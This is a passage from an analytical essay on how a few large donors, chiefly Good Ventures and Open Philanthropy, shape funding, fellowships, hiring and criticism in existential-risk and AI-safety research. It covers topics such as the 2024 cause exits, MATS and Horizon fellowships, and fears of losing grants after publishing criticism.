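Longview Philanthropy planned to give about $10 million a year to nuclear security, so Toma forecast that private funding would fall only 11% after 2023, from $47 million to $42 million. But she also had "very high confidence" that MacArthur's exit would cause a massive and perhaps irreversible loss of expertise.

Both could be true, because a new donor rarely supports the same people as the old one. MacArthur had funded several groups with few other major backers, and if Longview's money went elsewhere, those groups could collapse while the field's total funding barely changed. Toma urged new donors not to simply replace MacArthur's grants, and told those who wanted the field to pay more attention to global catastrophic risks that this was an unusually good time to reshape it. Specialists in other topics, such as the security of civilian reactors,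 might reasonably have found that advice less reassuring than the 11% figure.

Some knowledge carried over because Carl Robichaud, who co-led Longview's new programme, had previously managed nuclear grants at the Carnegie Corporation, the field's other leading funder. But the $10 million was only planned, and Toma listed Longview's future giving among her main uncertainties.

### The topics Good Ventures left

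In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, take on no new causes in the near term. The exits amounted to less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It had already told the affected grantees, and it said the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff.

Neither organisation published a list of the topics. Grantees and forum users assembled one, partly through *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, a public request for information posted later that year. The table combines their answers with statements from Open Philanthropy's staff.

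| Topic | How the exit is known | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digital minds (whether AI systems could matter morally) | Open Philanthropy's chief executive named it | Rethink Priorities, a research group, raised some money elsewhere but no long-term commitments; Good Ventures reopened the topic in October 2025 |
| Farmed shrimp and insects | Grantees reported it | The Navigation Fund, another grantmaker, agreed to cover two groups' work through 2026; a third had replaced only part of its money |
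| Wild animal welfare | Grantees reported it | The Navigation Fund agreed to cover the Wild Animal Initiative through 2026 |
| Some right-of-centre AI policy work in the United States | Open Philanthropy's staff confirmed it | Other donors paid for some; Good Ventures became open to more of it in October 2025 |
| Some work on macrostrategy and futurism | Implied when Good Ventures reopened it | Good Ventures considers it case by case |
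| Community-building for school pupils | Leaf, a charity in this area, reported it as an Open Philanthropy policy | Leaf knew of no replacement funder in late 2024 |

One forum user also listed gene editing but gave no details. Macrostrategy, the study of which large choices most affect humanity's long-term future, was a central subject at FHI, so the exits affected core existential-risk research as well as animal welfare.

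A cut that is small for the donor can be very large for a grantee. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure estimated that Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice, 5% of which is $30 million. The Shrimp Welfare Project relied on Open Philanthropy for 80–90% of its income.

### Moskovitz's reasons

Good Ventures attributed the exits to its leaders' limited time. It said it had added causes quickly, that each took time and energy to understand, and that it wanted to concentrate on causes its leaders believed in more strongly.

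Dustin Moskovitz explained further on the Effective Altruism Forum. Habryka had guessed that the couple objected to work that could harm their reputation or was "weird" in ways that caused other problems. Moskovitz at first called this basically right, although he thought such work harmed the whole effective altruism movement. For example, he thought research on digital minds might lead the public to think that worries about AI depend on machines becoming conscious, as in the Terminator films. He later withdrew his agreement because readers had taken him to be talking only about public relations. He wrote that energy, attention, stress and political influence were also limited, and "more finite than capital".

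Moskovitz also felt responsible for the later effects of his grants. In 2019 he and Tuna had funded a group for work unrelated to Chesa Boudin, a controversial San Francisco prosecutor whom the group later supported. Local people blamed the couple for backing Boudin, although Moskovitz had not voted for him. Moskovitz was also unpersuaded by the case for some topics. He had thought about insect welfare for a long time and was not convinced that it deserved his attention more than chickens, cows or pigs did.

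A limit on a donor's attention hurts small topics most, even if the donor thinks they are valuable, and new research questions nearly always start out small. Suppose a donor needs 20 hours a year to understand any topic well enough to defend it. A topic that receives $50 million takes 0.4 hours per million dollars, while one that receives $500,000 takes 40. A donor who is short of time will drop the smaller topic, however much good each dollar does there.

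### Grants that staff would have made

The 2024 exits show the limits of Moskovitz and Tuna's habit of delegating to Open Philanthropy. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that his staff had wanted to explore digital minds but that Good Ventures did not plan to fund the subject. Staff would also need a stronger case for any grant that took up Good Ventures' limited attention. He confirmed that Good Ventures had not deferred to his organisation in weighing the pros and cons. Habryka suggested that staff could no longer make a "non-trivial" share of their most valuable grants. Berger agreed that the share was "non-trivial", but thought that whether it was "huge" was a matter of judgement.

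Moskovitz wrote that experience had left him without enough trust in Open Philanthropy's judgement. Even if a programme officer thought a project on these topics was excellent, it no longer received a grant unless another donor agreed to fund it.

The account so far comes from the people who made the decisions. Habryka went further and suggested that staff would become worse at judging projects the donor had strong opinions about, because it would be hard to keep disagreeing with him. That is plausible, but he gave no example of staff changing an assessment for this reason.

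### What Habryka claimed

Habryka argued later in 2024 that the exits were much broader than the announcement implied. In his view, an applicant for long-term AI work now had to be someone Open Philanthropy thought "is not and will not be a PR risk". Under such a rule, the funder had to feel sure that even an applicant with a clean record would not say anything controversial in future. Researchers with unusual ideas would struggle to give that assurance, even if the actual risk of embarrassment was low.

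He also described the policy as a blacklist of people and associations. He wrote that a group that worked on a forbidden topic could not get money even for its other projects. Moskovitz partly confirmed this when he told Habryka that "broad strokes" had been necessary in practice, because he had no time to assess everyone individually and had been unhappy with too many past results.

Other parts of Habryka's account seem less accurate now. He listed organisations and researchers he thought could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money, and guessed, with considerable uncertainty, that Redwood Research was one of them. Coefficient Giving has since promised Redwood a very large grant. The policy may have changed in between, but the grant shows that even an informed outsider's guesses can be unreliable.

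Habryka also claimed that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work "even slightly right of center". Someone replied in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* that Open Philanthropy had supported the Niskanen Center, a think tank with libertarian roots, and a criminal justice project at the American Conservative Union. The second grant dates from 2021, so it doesn't show what the donors would accept in 2024.

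### Muehlhauser's reply

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance and policy, wrote in a late 2024 clarification that the organisation turned down the vast majority of the proposals it saw, for many reasons. Most of the guesses he had heard about why it refused particular proposals were wrong, he wrote. It often declined good projects because another funder was a better fit or because its staff had other priorities that quarter. He added that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it on fundamental points, including some who doubted that AI posed a catastrophic risk.

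In his clarification, he wrote that staff recommended right-of-centre projects to "several funders". A reader noticed that he had not said whether Good Ventures was among them. Muehlhauser then confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre AI advocacy, but he said the limits were fuzzy and much narrower than Habryka had claimed. He thought there was a shortage of promising projects rather than money, since other donors had millions of dollars available for them. Habryka doubted this and suspected that Open Philanthropy rarely met the people who could do such work.

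Muehlhauser was right that an applicant can infer little from one refusal. Suppose an applicant thinks there is a 20% chance that a donor has ruled out their kind of work. If the donor rejects 90% of eligible applicants anyway, a refusal should raise that estimate only to about 22%. Losing an existing grant is stronger evidence. If the donor normally renews 80% of eligible grants, losing one should raise the estimate from 20% to 56%. Habryka's best evidence was of this kind, because many of the people on his list had received Open Philanthropy's money, directly or indirectly, in 2022.

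### More donors since 2025

In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) described a major change of direction at Open Philanthropy, which began to do much more for other donors as Good Ventures approached the level of spending its founders wanted. Muehlhauser had already reported that in a year his colleagues had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other philanthropists to groups working on catastrophic risks, including some that Good Ventures had stopped funding.

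These donors turn down most of the recommendations they receive, but a project needs only one donor to accept. If staff take a proposal to five donors who each accept 30% of such proposals and decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts is 83%. The chance is lower when the donors share doubts, as they may about a politically awkward project.

In October 2025 Good Ventures became open again to funding some of the topics it had left, though Open Philanthropy's staff did not consider this a huge change because they were working more with other donors. Moskovitz also seems to have become more willing to let others choose his grants. In 2024 he argued that the public would hold him responsible for grants no matter who selected them, but he now gives partly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's panels.

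The change is still modest for most existential-risk researchers because much of the new outside money went to global health. Replacement funding for the abandoned animal topics is also insecure, because the Navigation Fund's commitments run only to the end of 2026 and often leave a group dependent on one large donor again.

### The right to leave

Moskovitz argued that people who want complete freedom over how they spend money should find donors who share their beliefs. His and Tuna's right not to fund work they do not believe in is hard to dispute. Donors would also be much less willing to try new fields if every grant committed them to permanent funding. Good Ventures openly acknowledged that it was probably leaving valuable opportunities for others to fund.

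Advance notice gives a group much more time to replace a main donor. Suppose a group spends $1 million a year, gets 85% of it from one donor and holds $500,000 in reserve. If the donor stops paying without warning, as happened to FTX's grantees when the exchange went bankrupt, the reserve lasts about seven months. If the donor keeps paying for 18 months after announcing its exit, the group has just over two years to find new money. The Shrimp Welfare Project had roughly 18 months' notice, since its existing grant was due to run until the end of 2025.

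MacArthur gave its whole field a public timetable and almost three years of further grants. Good Ventures told affected grantees privately but did not publish a list, so others could not tell whether their own plans had become unfundable. MacArthur's staff still thought they should have been clearer, and told the evaluators that a foundation should have a concrete plan from the start for how a programme will end.

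## Fellowships, hiring and careers

Donors can fund every stage of a career in AI safety, from a first course to the founding of an organisation. A donor that ends a researcher's grant may also support many of the other employers where the researcher could look for a job, and may have paid for the researcher's training.

### From a first course to a new organisation

A newcomer might begin with a course from BlueDot Impact, which has received at least a third of its money from Coefficient Giving. According to Manifund, BlueDot had also made 1,276 grants by 1 November 2026, worth $9.15 million in total, or about $7,200 each on average. BlueDot offers up to $200,000 to people switching to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, and takes 12 days on average to decide.

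The next step is often a research fellowship such as MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), which places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. Over 80% of fellows then get an extension of 6 to 12 months with a stipend of $7,680 a month, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*. MATS's *Financial Transparency* page lists $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025, of which $20.0 million (96%) came from Coefficient and Good Ventures. In 2024, Coefficient gave about 65% of a much smaller total, $6.2 million. Some of the 2025 money may be for later years.

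The Horizon Fellowship can provide a first post for people more interested in policy. It funds one or two years of work in a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank, according to a notice from Rutgers University. More than 100 people have been fellows. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes a selection process of written questions, interviews, reference checks and a paid work test. Applicants need to show an interest in emerging technology but don't need policy experience.

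Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to the institute that runs the fellowship between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million, or 39%, and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave $6.5 million. Coefficient has paid MATS through that foundation. If Moskovitz and Tuna also provided the $6.5 million, their share would be about 61%.

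People who want to start an organisation can apply to Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders that opened in September 2026. Manifund reports that grants start at $200,000 and can exceed $200 million, and that Coefficient automatically discards submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI.

One person could go through most of these steps on Coefficient's money. But different people would select that person each time, since BlueDot and MATS choose their own grantees and fellows.

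### How MATS chooses fellows

MATS (2026), a statistical analysis of five cohorts of applicants, is the most detailed account of selection in the field. It is published on a standalone website, so it may not be an official MATS publication.

For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS used a language model to screen out applicants who clearly fell short and grade the rest. In the experimental research track, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. Experience far from the mentors' subjects reduced the research score by 40%. Mentors then ranked the applicants they wanted. According to MATS's *10.0 process & design questions*, 189 of the 2,203 applicants made at least one mentor's list, and 126, or 5.7% of all applicants, received offers.

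MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those who did not. Applicants with such a referee made up 11% of the pool but 26% of those ranked. This doesn't prove that the references caused the difference, because people with such referees have often already done relevant work.

MATS also has to choose its mentors. For winter 2024–25, 87 people asked to supervise a total of 223 fellows, and MATS expected to have room for 80 fellows. *MATS mentor selection* explains that MATS wanted experts with a range of views within the AI existential safety field to rate the candidates' research directions. Someone who thinks the whole field is mistaken would therefore have had little say in those ratings.

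### A job market with one main funder

The AI safety job market is not quite a monopsony, a market with a single buyer. Coefficient's grantees hire their own staff, and rejected applicants can also try AI companies, government institutes or groups with other donors. Machine-learning engineers have far more of these options than philosophers.

Applicants have fewer independent chances of a job when employers rely on the same information. Suppose an applicant applies to five employers and has a 20% chance with each. If the employers decide independently, the chance of at least one offer is 67%. If all five call the same former mentor and follow the mentor's advice, the chance is still 20%. In a field with many unconnected employers, the applicant could find some who had never heard of the mentor. This is harder when most employers share a funder and meet at the same events.

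However, private references could matter for a reason unrelated to donors. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum page on hiring needs, points to a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others. Employers without time to train people want someone who can work alone, so they look for applicants who have already worked with a colleague they trust. If that is right, references would still matter even if the field had ten equal funders.

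The shortage of mentors also limits where rejected applicants can go. In an older comment, Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote that the programme accepted about 15% of applicants, and that many of those rejected were very proficient but could not find better options. Still, a first rejection does not seem to shut people out of the field permanently. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-time applicants, although stronger applicants may be more likely to reapply.

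### Grants without applications

According to Manifund, Coefficient usually finds its grants through its own research rather than through applications. This can save good researchers from writing long proposals that are unlikely to be funded. But programme officers may never notice someone outside the network, however good their work is.

Suppose there are 100 equally good projects, half of them by people the funder's staff know. The staff hear about 80% of the projects by people they know and 20% of the others, then fund half of those they hear about in each group. They would fund 20 projects by people they know and 5 by people they don't. Even a full record of refusals would make the process look fair, because the staff would have funded the same share of the projects they considered from each group.

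Six of the thirteen funders in Manifund's table take general applications. They expect to give $142 million in 2026, under 8% of the forecast total. More than that is open to outsiders, because Coefficient also has two open calls, for training and events, as well as Project Tailwind. BlueDot offers to introduce its seed grantees to Coefficient and Longview. Open competitions can be as selective as fellowships. When grantmaking.ai, a new initiative under Manifund, gave away $1 million in 2026, it funded 33 of 581 applications (5.7%), the same rate as MATS.

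### Horizon fellows in Congress

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, had three main allies on AI legislation, each with a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

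Critics feared that the fellows would shift Congress's attention from harms that AI was already causing, such as bias and loss of privacy, to speculative dangers. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay fellows' salaries, but Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, said fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests. This stricter rule would have kept Horizon's AI fellows from working on the subject they knew best.

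Fortune (2023) described the influence as covert. That seems too strong, since Politico found many of the placements on Horizon's own website. David Skaggs, a former congressman, objected more narrowly that paying through Horizon made the original source of the money harder to see.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy spokesman Mike Levine said Horizon's founders had started the programme as consultants to his organisation, which even then "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows". Several congressional offices said their own staff directed the fellows' work.

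An Open Philanthropy description of the programme from August 2022 complicates these replies. It said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology, and that it valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview. Candidates could be interested in a risk without believing it was high, but the wording probably discouraged some sceptics from applying. Horizon's fellowship page had no such wording by the time of Politico's article. The accuracy of Levine's statement also depends on whether consultants working for Open Philanthropy count as part of the organisation.

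Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed out that other groups fund technology fellows in Congress, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science. TechCongress placed 15 fellows in 2026, according to its *Where They're Serving*. But both groups have financial ties to Horizon. Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE*, another compilation of tax data, lists Horizon grants of $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the association.

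### Open Philanthropy's support for RAND

Politico also reported that Open Philanthropy gave the RAND Corporation, a large think tank, $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on AI risk and $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants at his discretion. Open Philanthropy records a further $2.5 million gift on the same terms, part of which Matheny put towards technology policy training.

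In the same month as the AI grant, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed a proposal for licensing advanced AI and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. He stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman said the proposal was not yet final and that strict guidelines "prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes".

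The guidelines may well stop a donor from changing a report, but they matter less if the donor has chosen a leader whose views it already knows. Matheny was a prominent figure in effective altruism and had been founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which started with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. CSET likewise told Politico that it had complete discretion over its research and recommendations. Horizon placed fellows at both RAND and CSET, so Open Philanthropy could be paying for both a think tank's research and some of the people doing it.

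### Staff who work on both sides

Matheny's career shows how a funder's support can follow a person from one employer to another. Other people have worked for funders and grantees at the same time, or moved between them. Horizon's founders went from consulting for Open Philanthropy to running one of its grantees. Jake Mendel, a Coefficient programme officer for technical AI safety, is also a mentor at MATS, according to his profile there, *Jake Mendel*. Michael Belinsky, who led AI safety grantmaking at Schmidt Sciences, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026.

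A grantmaker who supervises research probably understands it better than one who only reads proposals. But a fellow may hesitate to disagree with a mentor whose employer could fund their next project, and the mentor will know that fellow's work much better than a stranger's.

MATS has a conflict-of-interest policy, and RAND said it had reviewed Matheny's position as a trustee at the AI company Anthropic. A disclosure rule like the Gates Foundation's would cover a programme officer judging a grant to an organisation they also work for, but not a researcher who hopes to work for the funder next year.

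### Where fellows go

About 80% of MATS alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and around 10% have helped found an organisation or research team, according to *Applying to MATS*. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that everyone who had completed the Horizon Fellowship stayed in policy or public service. Horizon's 2025 advertisement on Rise, a jobs board, makes a similar claim but also counts graduate study.

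These figures don't show how much the fellowships changed anyone's career, because people who already want such jobs are the most likely to apply. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more informative. Of the 123 alumni who answered a 2025 MATS survey, 32 credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Those who replied were probably more successful than the average alumnus.

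### Whether dissenters are hired less often

Nobody seems to have published data on whether existential-risk organisations are less likely to hire people with dissenting views. The closest evidence is from MATS, which asked applicants for summer 2026 to rank AI risks and scored how closely each answer matched a reference ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* divides the applicants into fifths by that score.

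| Agreement with the reference ranking | Average score out of 100 | Applicants whom a mentor ranked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest fifth | 40.5 | 3.8% |
| Second | 57.9 | 5.3% |
| Third | 69.7 | 8.4% |
| Fourth | 81.2 | 10.5% |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 15.1% |

The applicants who agreed most were four times as likely to make a mentor's list as those who agreed least. But some low scorers may have known little about the subject or rushed the question rather than disagreed, and they would probably have done badly on the rest of the application too. The analysis recommends keeping the question as "a cheap and effective screen". If MATS uses it that way, it could reject well-informed sceptics along with careless applicants.

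A proper test would vary only the applicant's stated opinion. Researchers could take real applications from past years, remove the names, and write two equally well-argued answers for each, one calling extinction from AI a serious risk and the other calling it remote. Each reviewer would see one version, chosen at random. If reviewers accepted 10% of the first group and 5% of the second, the study would need about 430 applications in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. MATS receives enough applications in a single round to run such a study.

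That experiment would miss sceptics who never apply. Researchers would also need to ask people who decided not to apply about their beliefs and their reasons, then follow accepted and rejected applicants for several years. Even if sceptics clearly fared worse, the funder might not be the cause, since mentors may prefer people who agree with them regardless of who pays.

### People universities would not have hired

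Universities usually expect a doctorate for a research post, but many applicants to the MATS fellowship have only a bachelor's degree. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* puts their share at between 35% and 44% in the five cohorts it covers. These figures don't show how many of them were admitted. MATS pays for housing, meals and travel, which makes it easier for people without savings to take part. Its fellows have co-authored more than 160 papers, with over 7,800 citations.

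Horizon's *2026 Horizon Fellowship* announcement says that the programme puts ability and knowledge above formal credentials and has helped engineers, historians, lawyers and doctors move into public service. Zwetsloot argued that government offices need such people partly to withstand corporate lobbyists, and he hoped governments would eventually employ enough experts of their own to make the fellowship unnecessary.

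A university can also keep out people whom a donor is willing to fund, as Oxford did when it froze the Future of Humanity Institute's hiring. Critics of fellowships therefore have to compare them with the existing gatekeepers in universities and governments. Fellowships have probably let in many people who would otherwise have had no route into the field. But a researcher who enters without a doctorate may struggle to move to a university later and, unless they have skills that companies want, will depend more on the donors who let them in.

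## Criticism and the fear of losing grants

A researcher who depends on one donor may soften or withhold criticism of that donor, or of ideas the donor likes, for fear of losing funding, even if the donor would not mind. This is called a chilling effect. The best-known example in existential-risk research involves a paper that two people in the field published in December 2021, although senior colleagues had tried to talk them out of it.

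### What Cremer and Kemp argued

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer, then at FHI, and Luke Kemp of CSER criticised the field's most influential school of thought, which they called the "techno-utopian approach". They traced it to Bostrom and described it as a mixture of transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the view that we should create as much well-being as possible, no matter who has it) and strong longtermism (the view that we may be obliged to choose whatever has the best effects on the far future). Under Bostrom's definition, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches technological maturity, whether because a nuclear war kills everyone or because people live fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp doubted that many people would see these outcomes as equally bad. They also distrusted calculations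 that multiply tiny, uncertain probabilities by enormous numbers of future people, and warned that governments could use the fear of extinction to justify mass surveillance and emergency powers. They wanted researchers to study how humanity might die out separately from what kind of future would be good, to adopt better risk-assessment methods from other fields, and to make policy recommendations more democratic.

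Very little of the paper is about donors. A footnote lists some of the field's largest gifts, including over $14 million from Open Philanthropy to FHI, and one sentence describes Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, as someone who "strongly echoes" the approach. Far more of the criticism concerns the work of Bostrom, who ran FHI, where Cremer worked. Colleagues could therefore have been uneasy about the paper for reasons unrelated to grants.

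### The attempts to stop publication

In a post that accompanied the paper, Cremer and Kemp said that colleagues had urged them not to publish and that senior scholars had privately feared for their funding. They said they did not know whether the fear was warranted. About ten critics within effective altruism, writing under the shared pseudonym ConcernedEAs, made the stronger claim that several senior figures had tried to prevent publication, largely for fear of offending powerful funders, and that the dispute caused conflict within CSER for much of 2021. Cremer and Kemp lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors".

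Cremer, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as CarlaZoeC, recalled people telling her that the paper would damage an institution. None of these accounts includes a threat from a funder. Cremer refuses to name the people whose actions she criticises because she wants the debate to be about incentives, not individuals. That is considerate, but it means nobody can ask the senior scholars what they said or why they were afraid.

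Their alleged behaviour would make sense even if they thought a penalty was unlikely. If a paper has a 2% chance of costing an institute a $10 million grant, the expected loss is $200,000, and most of it would fall on colleagues who didn't write the paper. An author who is willing to risk their own salary may therefore still come under pressure from colleagues who don't want to risk theirs.

The paper grew out of a draft by Kemp and Émile Torres, a philosopher who had become a fierce critic of longtermism. Cremer saw the draft in December 2020 and thought it needed major rewriting. Their three-way collaboration then ended, partly because Torres had already published much of the material separately. A sceptic might suspect that colleagues objected to Torres rather than to the criticism. Cremer replied that the people whose discomfort she had described knew nothing about the earlier collaboration.

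Cremer acknowledged that the paper's likely reception was one reason for dropping Torres as a co-author, because many effective altruists had started to discount anything connected with Torres's name. She and Kemp also worked hard on the paper's tone. About 30 people commented on drafts, and some outsiders thought the result too timid. Cremer says they moderated the tone to persuade readers, though a chilling effect could also lead authors to soften their criticism.

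### How people responded

Some readers doubted that people's fear was evidence of a real danger. In *The Culture of Fear in Effective Altruism*, a forum discussion from February 2022, one commenter said that in their experience critics "are taken seriously", and asked anyone who had experienced a chilling effect to give details, privately if necessary. Another had heard the leaders of several organisations speak frankly about their own failings, and had seen an organisation respond respectfully to substantial criticism from a group. These observations are useful, but people who feel comfortable commenting in public are the least likely to have been frightened into silence.

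Funders offered reassurance, and Cremer thanked one commenter for a public statement that she thought would help "anyone who might worry about funding". ConcernedEAs accepted that prominent funders meant it when they said they valued pluralism and wanted applicants to share their real views. ConcernedEAs still found the promise hard to trust because they saw few deep critics among grant recipients and had heard grantmakers dismiss scientific work on the grounds that its authors did not share the movement's values.

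A funder's promise not to punish critics is weak evidence, since a funder who intended to punish them would be unlikely to say so. A grant to a known critic would be more convincing. The reasons Moskovitz later gave for leaving some topics in 2024 may also have made such promises less reassuring. An applicant who had read those reasons might wonder whether an embarrassing paper would use up some of Moskovitz's limited energy, even if he had no wish to punish critics.

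Cremer's experience after publication was better than she had feared. She wrote that effective altruists had so far been kind to her, and hoped other potential critics would look at her example and think "see it's not so bad!" Neither author seems to have reported losing a grant because of the paper. But by the time of the arguments after FTX's collapse, she was tired of effective altruists telling her she was arguing in bad faith.

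A version of *Democratising Risk* appeared as the second chapter of an anthology (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), with the main argument and the remark about Karnofsky intact. Cremer and Kemp still complained that billionaires and millionaires supported the field disproportionately and often held advisory positions in it. Two other chapters also discuss democracy in research or policy on existential risk. The paper's publication shows that the attempts to stop it failed, and that researchers at two donor-supported institutes could criticise the ideas behind their own field in print. But we can't infer from it how many people with similar criticisms gave up after the first warning from a colleague.

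### Anonymous critics

ConcernedEAs published *Doing EA Better* in January 2023. Most of its contributors worked on existential risk, and most either had insecure jobs that depended on grants or were living on savings while they applied for funding. They distinguished "shallow" criticism, which proposes technical adjustments in effective altruism's own language, from "deep" criticism, which suggests that the movement's basic methods are wrong or its prominent figures mistaken. In their view, effective altruists welcomed shallow criticism but resisted deep criticism, so it was rational for anyone hoping for a grant to put a deep criticism aside.

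The post shows that about ten people thought signing it was risky enough to give up any credit for more than 20,000 words of work, but because nobody can check who they were, it cannot show that they would have suffered for signing. They said they would probably stay anonymous until they saw "costly signals" that deep criticism would not harm a person's career, funding or social life. Of these three concerns, only funding is directly about donors.

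Readers asked for examples of good criticism that effective altruists had ignored or suppressed. ConcernedEAs replied that there would be few examples because critics who are afraid do not publish. They cited *Democratising Risk* and their own post, both of which had been published, and several commenters who said they had kept quiet about particular issues because they feared losing access to funding or events.

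The answer is partly right, but it makes the claim very hard to test. If published criticism proves that critics face pressure, and missing criticism proves that the pressure worked, nothing could count against the theory. But abandoned work usually leaves traces, such as a draft, an email to a co-author or a withdrawn talk, and a trusted outsider could collect these in confidence. Five documented cases in which a researcher dropped a finished paper after a warning about funding would be better evidence than another anonymous essay.

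Another difficulty is that a funder may reject critics because it thinks their work is poor. A commenter in *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* gave the example of the philosopher Alice Crary, who had called effective altruism "a textbook case of moral corruption". The commenter doubted that any movement would give such critics "enthusiastic funding", and thought many of effective altruism's opponents had bad arguments. As with Good Ventures' exits, losing an existing grant would be better evidence of a penalty for criticism than being refused a new one.

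### Reforms that Cremer proposed before FTX collapsed

Cremer had also tried to criticise the movement in private. Before FTX collapsed, she met the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, and gave him a list of possible reforms, which she described as standard protections against misconduct in large organisations. They included measures on transparency, whistleblower protection and spreading funding decisions among more people. She then emailed him a plan to gather data and test some of her claims about decentralised funding, and offered to advise whoever led the work. MacAskill said he was busy and would pass it to his team. Cremer said she never heard from them.

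After the collapse, MacAskill said he had been wrong to give such measures a low priority. Cremer claimed only that they would have reduced the risk of the disaster, not that they would certainly have prevented it. The post *If EA Community-Building Could Be Net-Negative, What Follows?* describes many of her proposals as obviously worth adopting, and its author was surprised that effective altruists had not discussed them more since the collapse.

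The episode is evidence of neglect rather than retaliation. Leaders can discourage criticism by ignoring it, because people stop spending time on proposals that nobody reads, but this is different from the fear of losing a grant. Cremer also reported some interest from donors. FTX's grantmakers had been willing to fund several projects she cared about and had experimented with regranting, an idea she supported. *The EA community does not own its donors money* includes a joking "a brief word from our sponsors" from someone who had "seriously considered" one of her proposals.

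Reactions to Cremer's public criticism were mixed. Her essay *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023) sets out her case and mentions private messages from people who were afraid to speak. When Griffes (2023), in *[Link] How effective altruists ignored risk*, shared it on the forum, a commenter objected to "a few potshots" but thought she raised some very legitimate concerns and hoped she would keep engaging with the community. The private messages suggest that others shared her worries, but we cannot tell from them how many, because people who felt free to speak had less reason to write to her.

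### Prizes for criticism

In 2022, effective altruists also held a contest with cash prizes for criticism of the movement's ideas and organisations. One entrant, who used a pseudonym for fear of damaging their career, warned about conflicts of interest and the danger of taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried. The entry did not win a prize, and Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed later that year.

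That looks bad in hindsight, but most contest entries win nothing, and the judges may have thought others were better argued. The pseudonym is more informative, because it shows that even an explicit invitation to criticise, with prize money, did not persuade this author that it was safe to use their own name.

Open Philanthropy ran its own contest in 2023, for essays that might change its views on AI. Several winners argued that dangerous AI was less likely or further away than many people in the field believed. One argued that financial markets were not pricing in an economic transformation from AI within the next 30 years. Open Philanthropy was willing to reward people who challenged beliefs on which it had staked hundreds of millions of dollars, which is good evidence that it did not pay only for agreement.

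But the funder chose the question about AI forecasts, so nobody had to criticise a programme officer's judgement, the donors' politics or the organisation's treatment of a grantee. Winning a prize for an essay also doesn't guarantee a salary in two years' time, which is what researchers mostly worry about. To learn whether contests reduce the fear of losing grants, organisers could ask entrants whether they would have published the same criticism without the contest, and compare how often grantees and people with independent jobs entered anonymously.

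Some critics also publish regularly while they or their employers take the donors' money. Muehlhauser claimed that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it on fundamental points. If accurate, this would be stronger evidence that it tolerates dissent than any contest. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, published Hendrycks's complaint about grantmakers who favoured interpretability. Such cases show that donors permit some criticism, but they are less useful for estimating how much is missing, because they include only the people who spoke.

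### Why public critics are a misleading sample

In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, each has a serious criticism of the field's main donor. Twenty have secure jobs and 80 depend on the donor. Three-quarters of the secure researchers publish their criticism, but only a tenth of the dependent ones do. The public hears from 15 secure critics and 8 dependent ones.

Suppose the donor stops funding half of the dependent critics who speak out and cannot cut funding for the other critics. Four of the 23 public critics, or 17%, lose their funding. An observer who counted only public critics would conclude that speaking out was fairly safe, but a dependent researcher considering it would face a 50% risk.

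The donor could also tolerate all criticism, and the 72 silent dependent researchers could be wrong about the danger. The same 23 people would then publish, and none would lose a grant. An outsider could hardly tell the two cases apart, because the outcomes differ for only four people, each of whom might have lost a grant for some other reason. Dependent researchers would see few examples that could correct their mistake, so an unwarranted fear could last for years.

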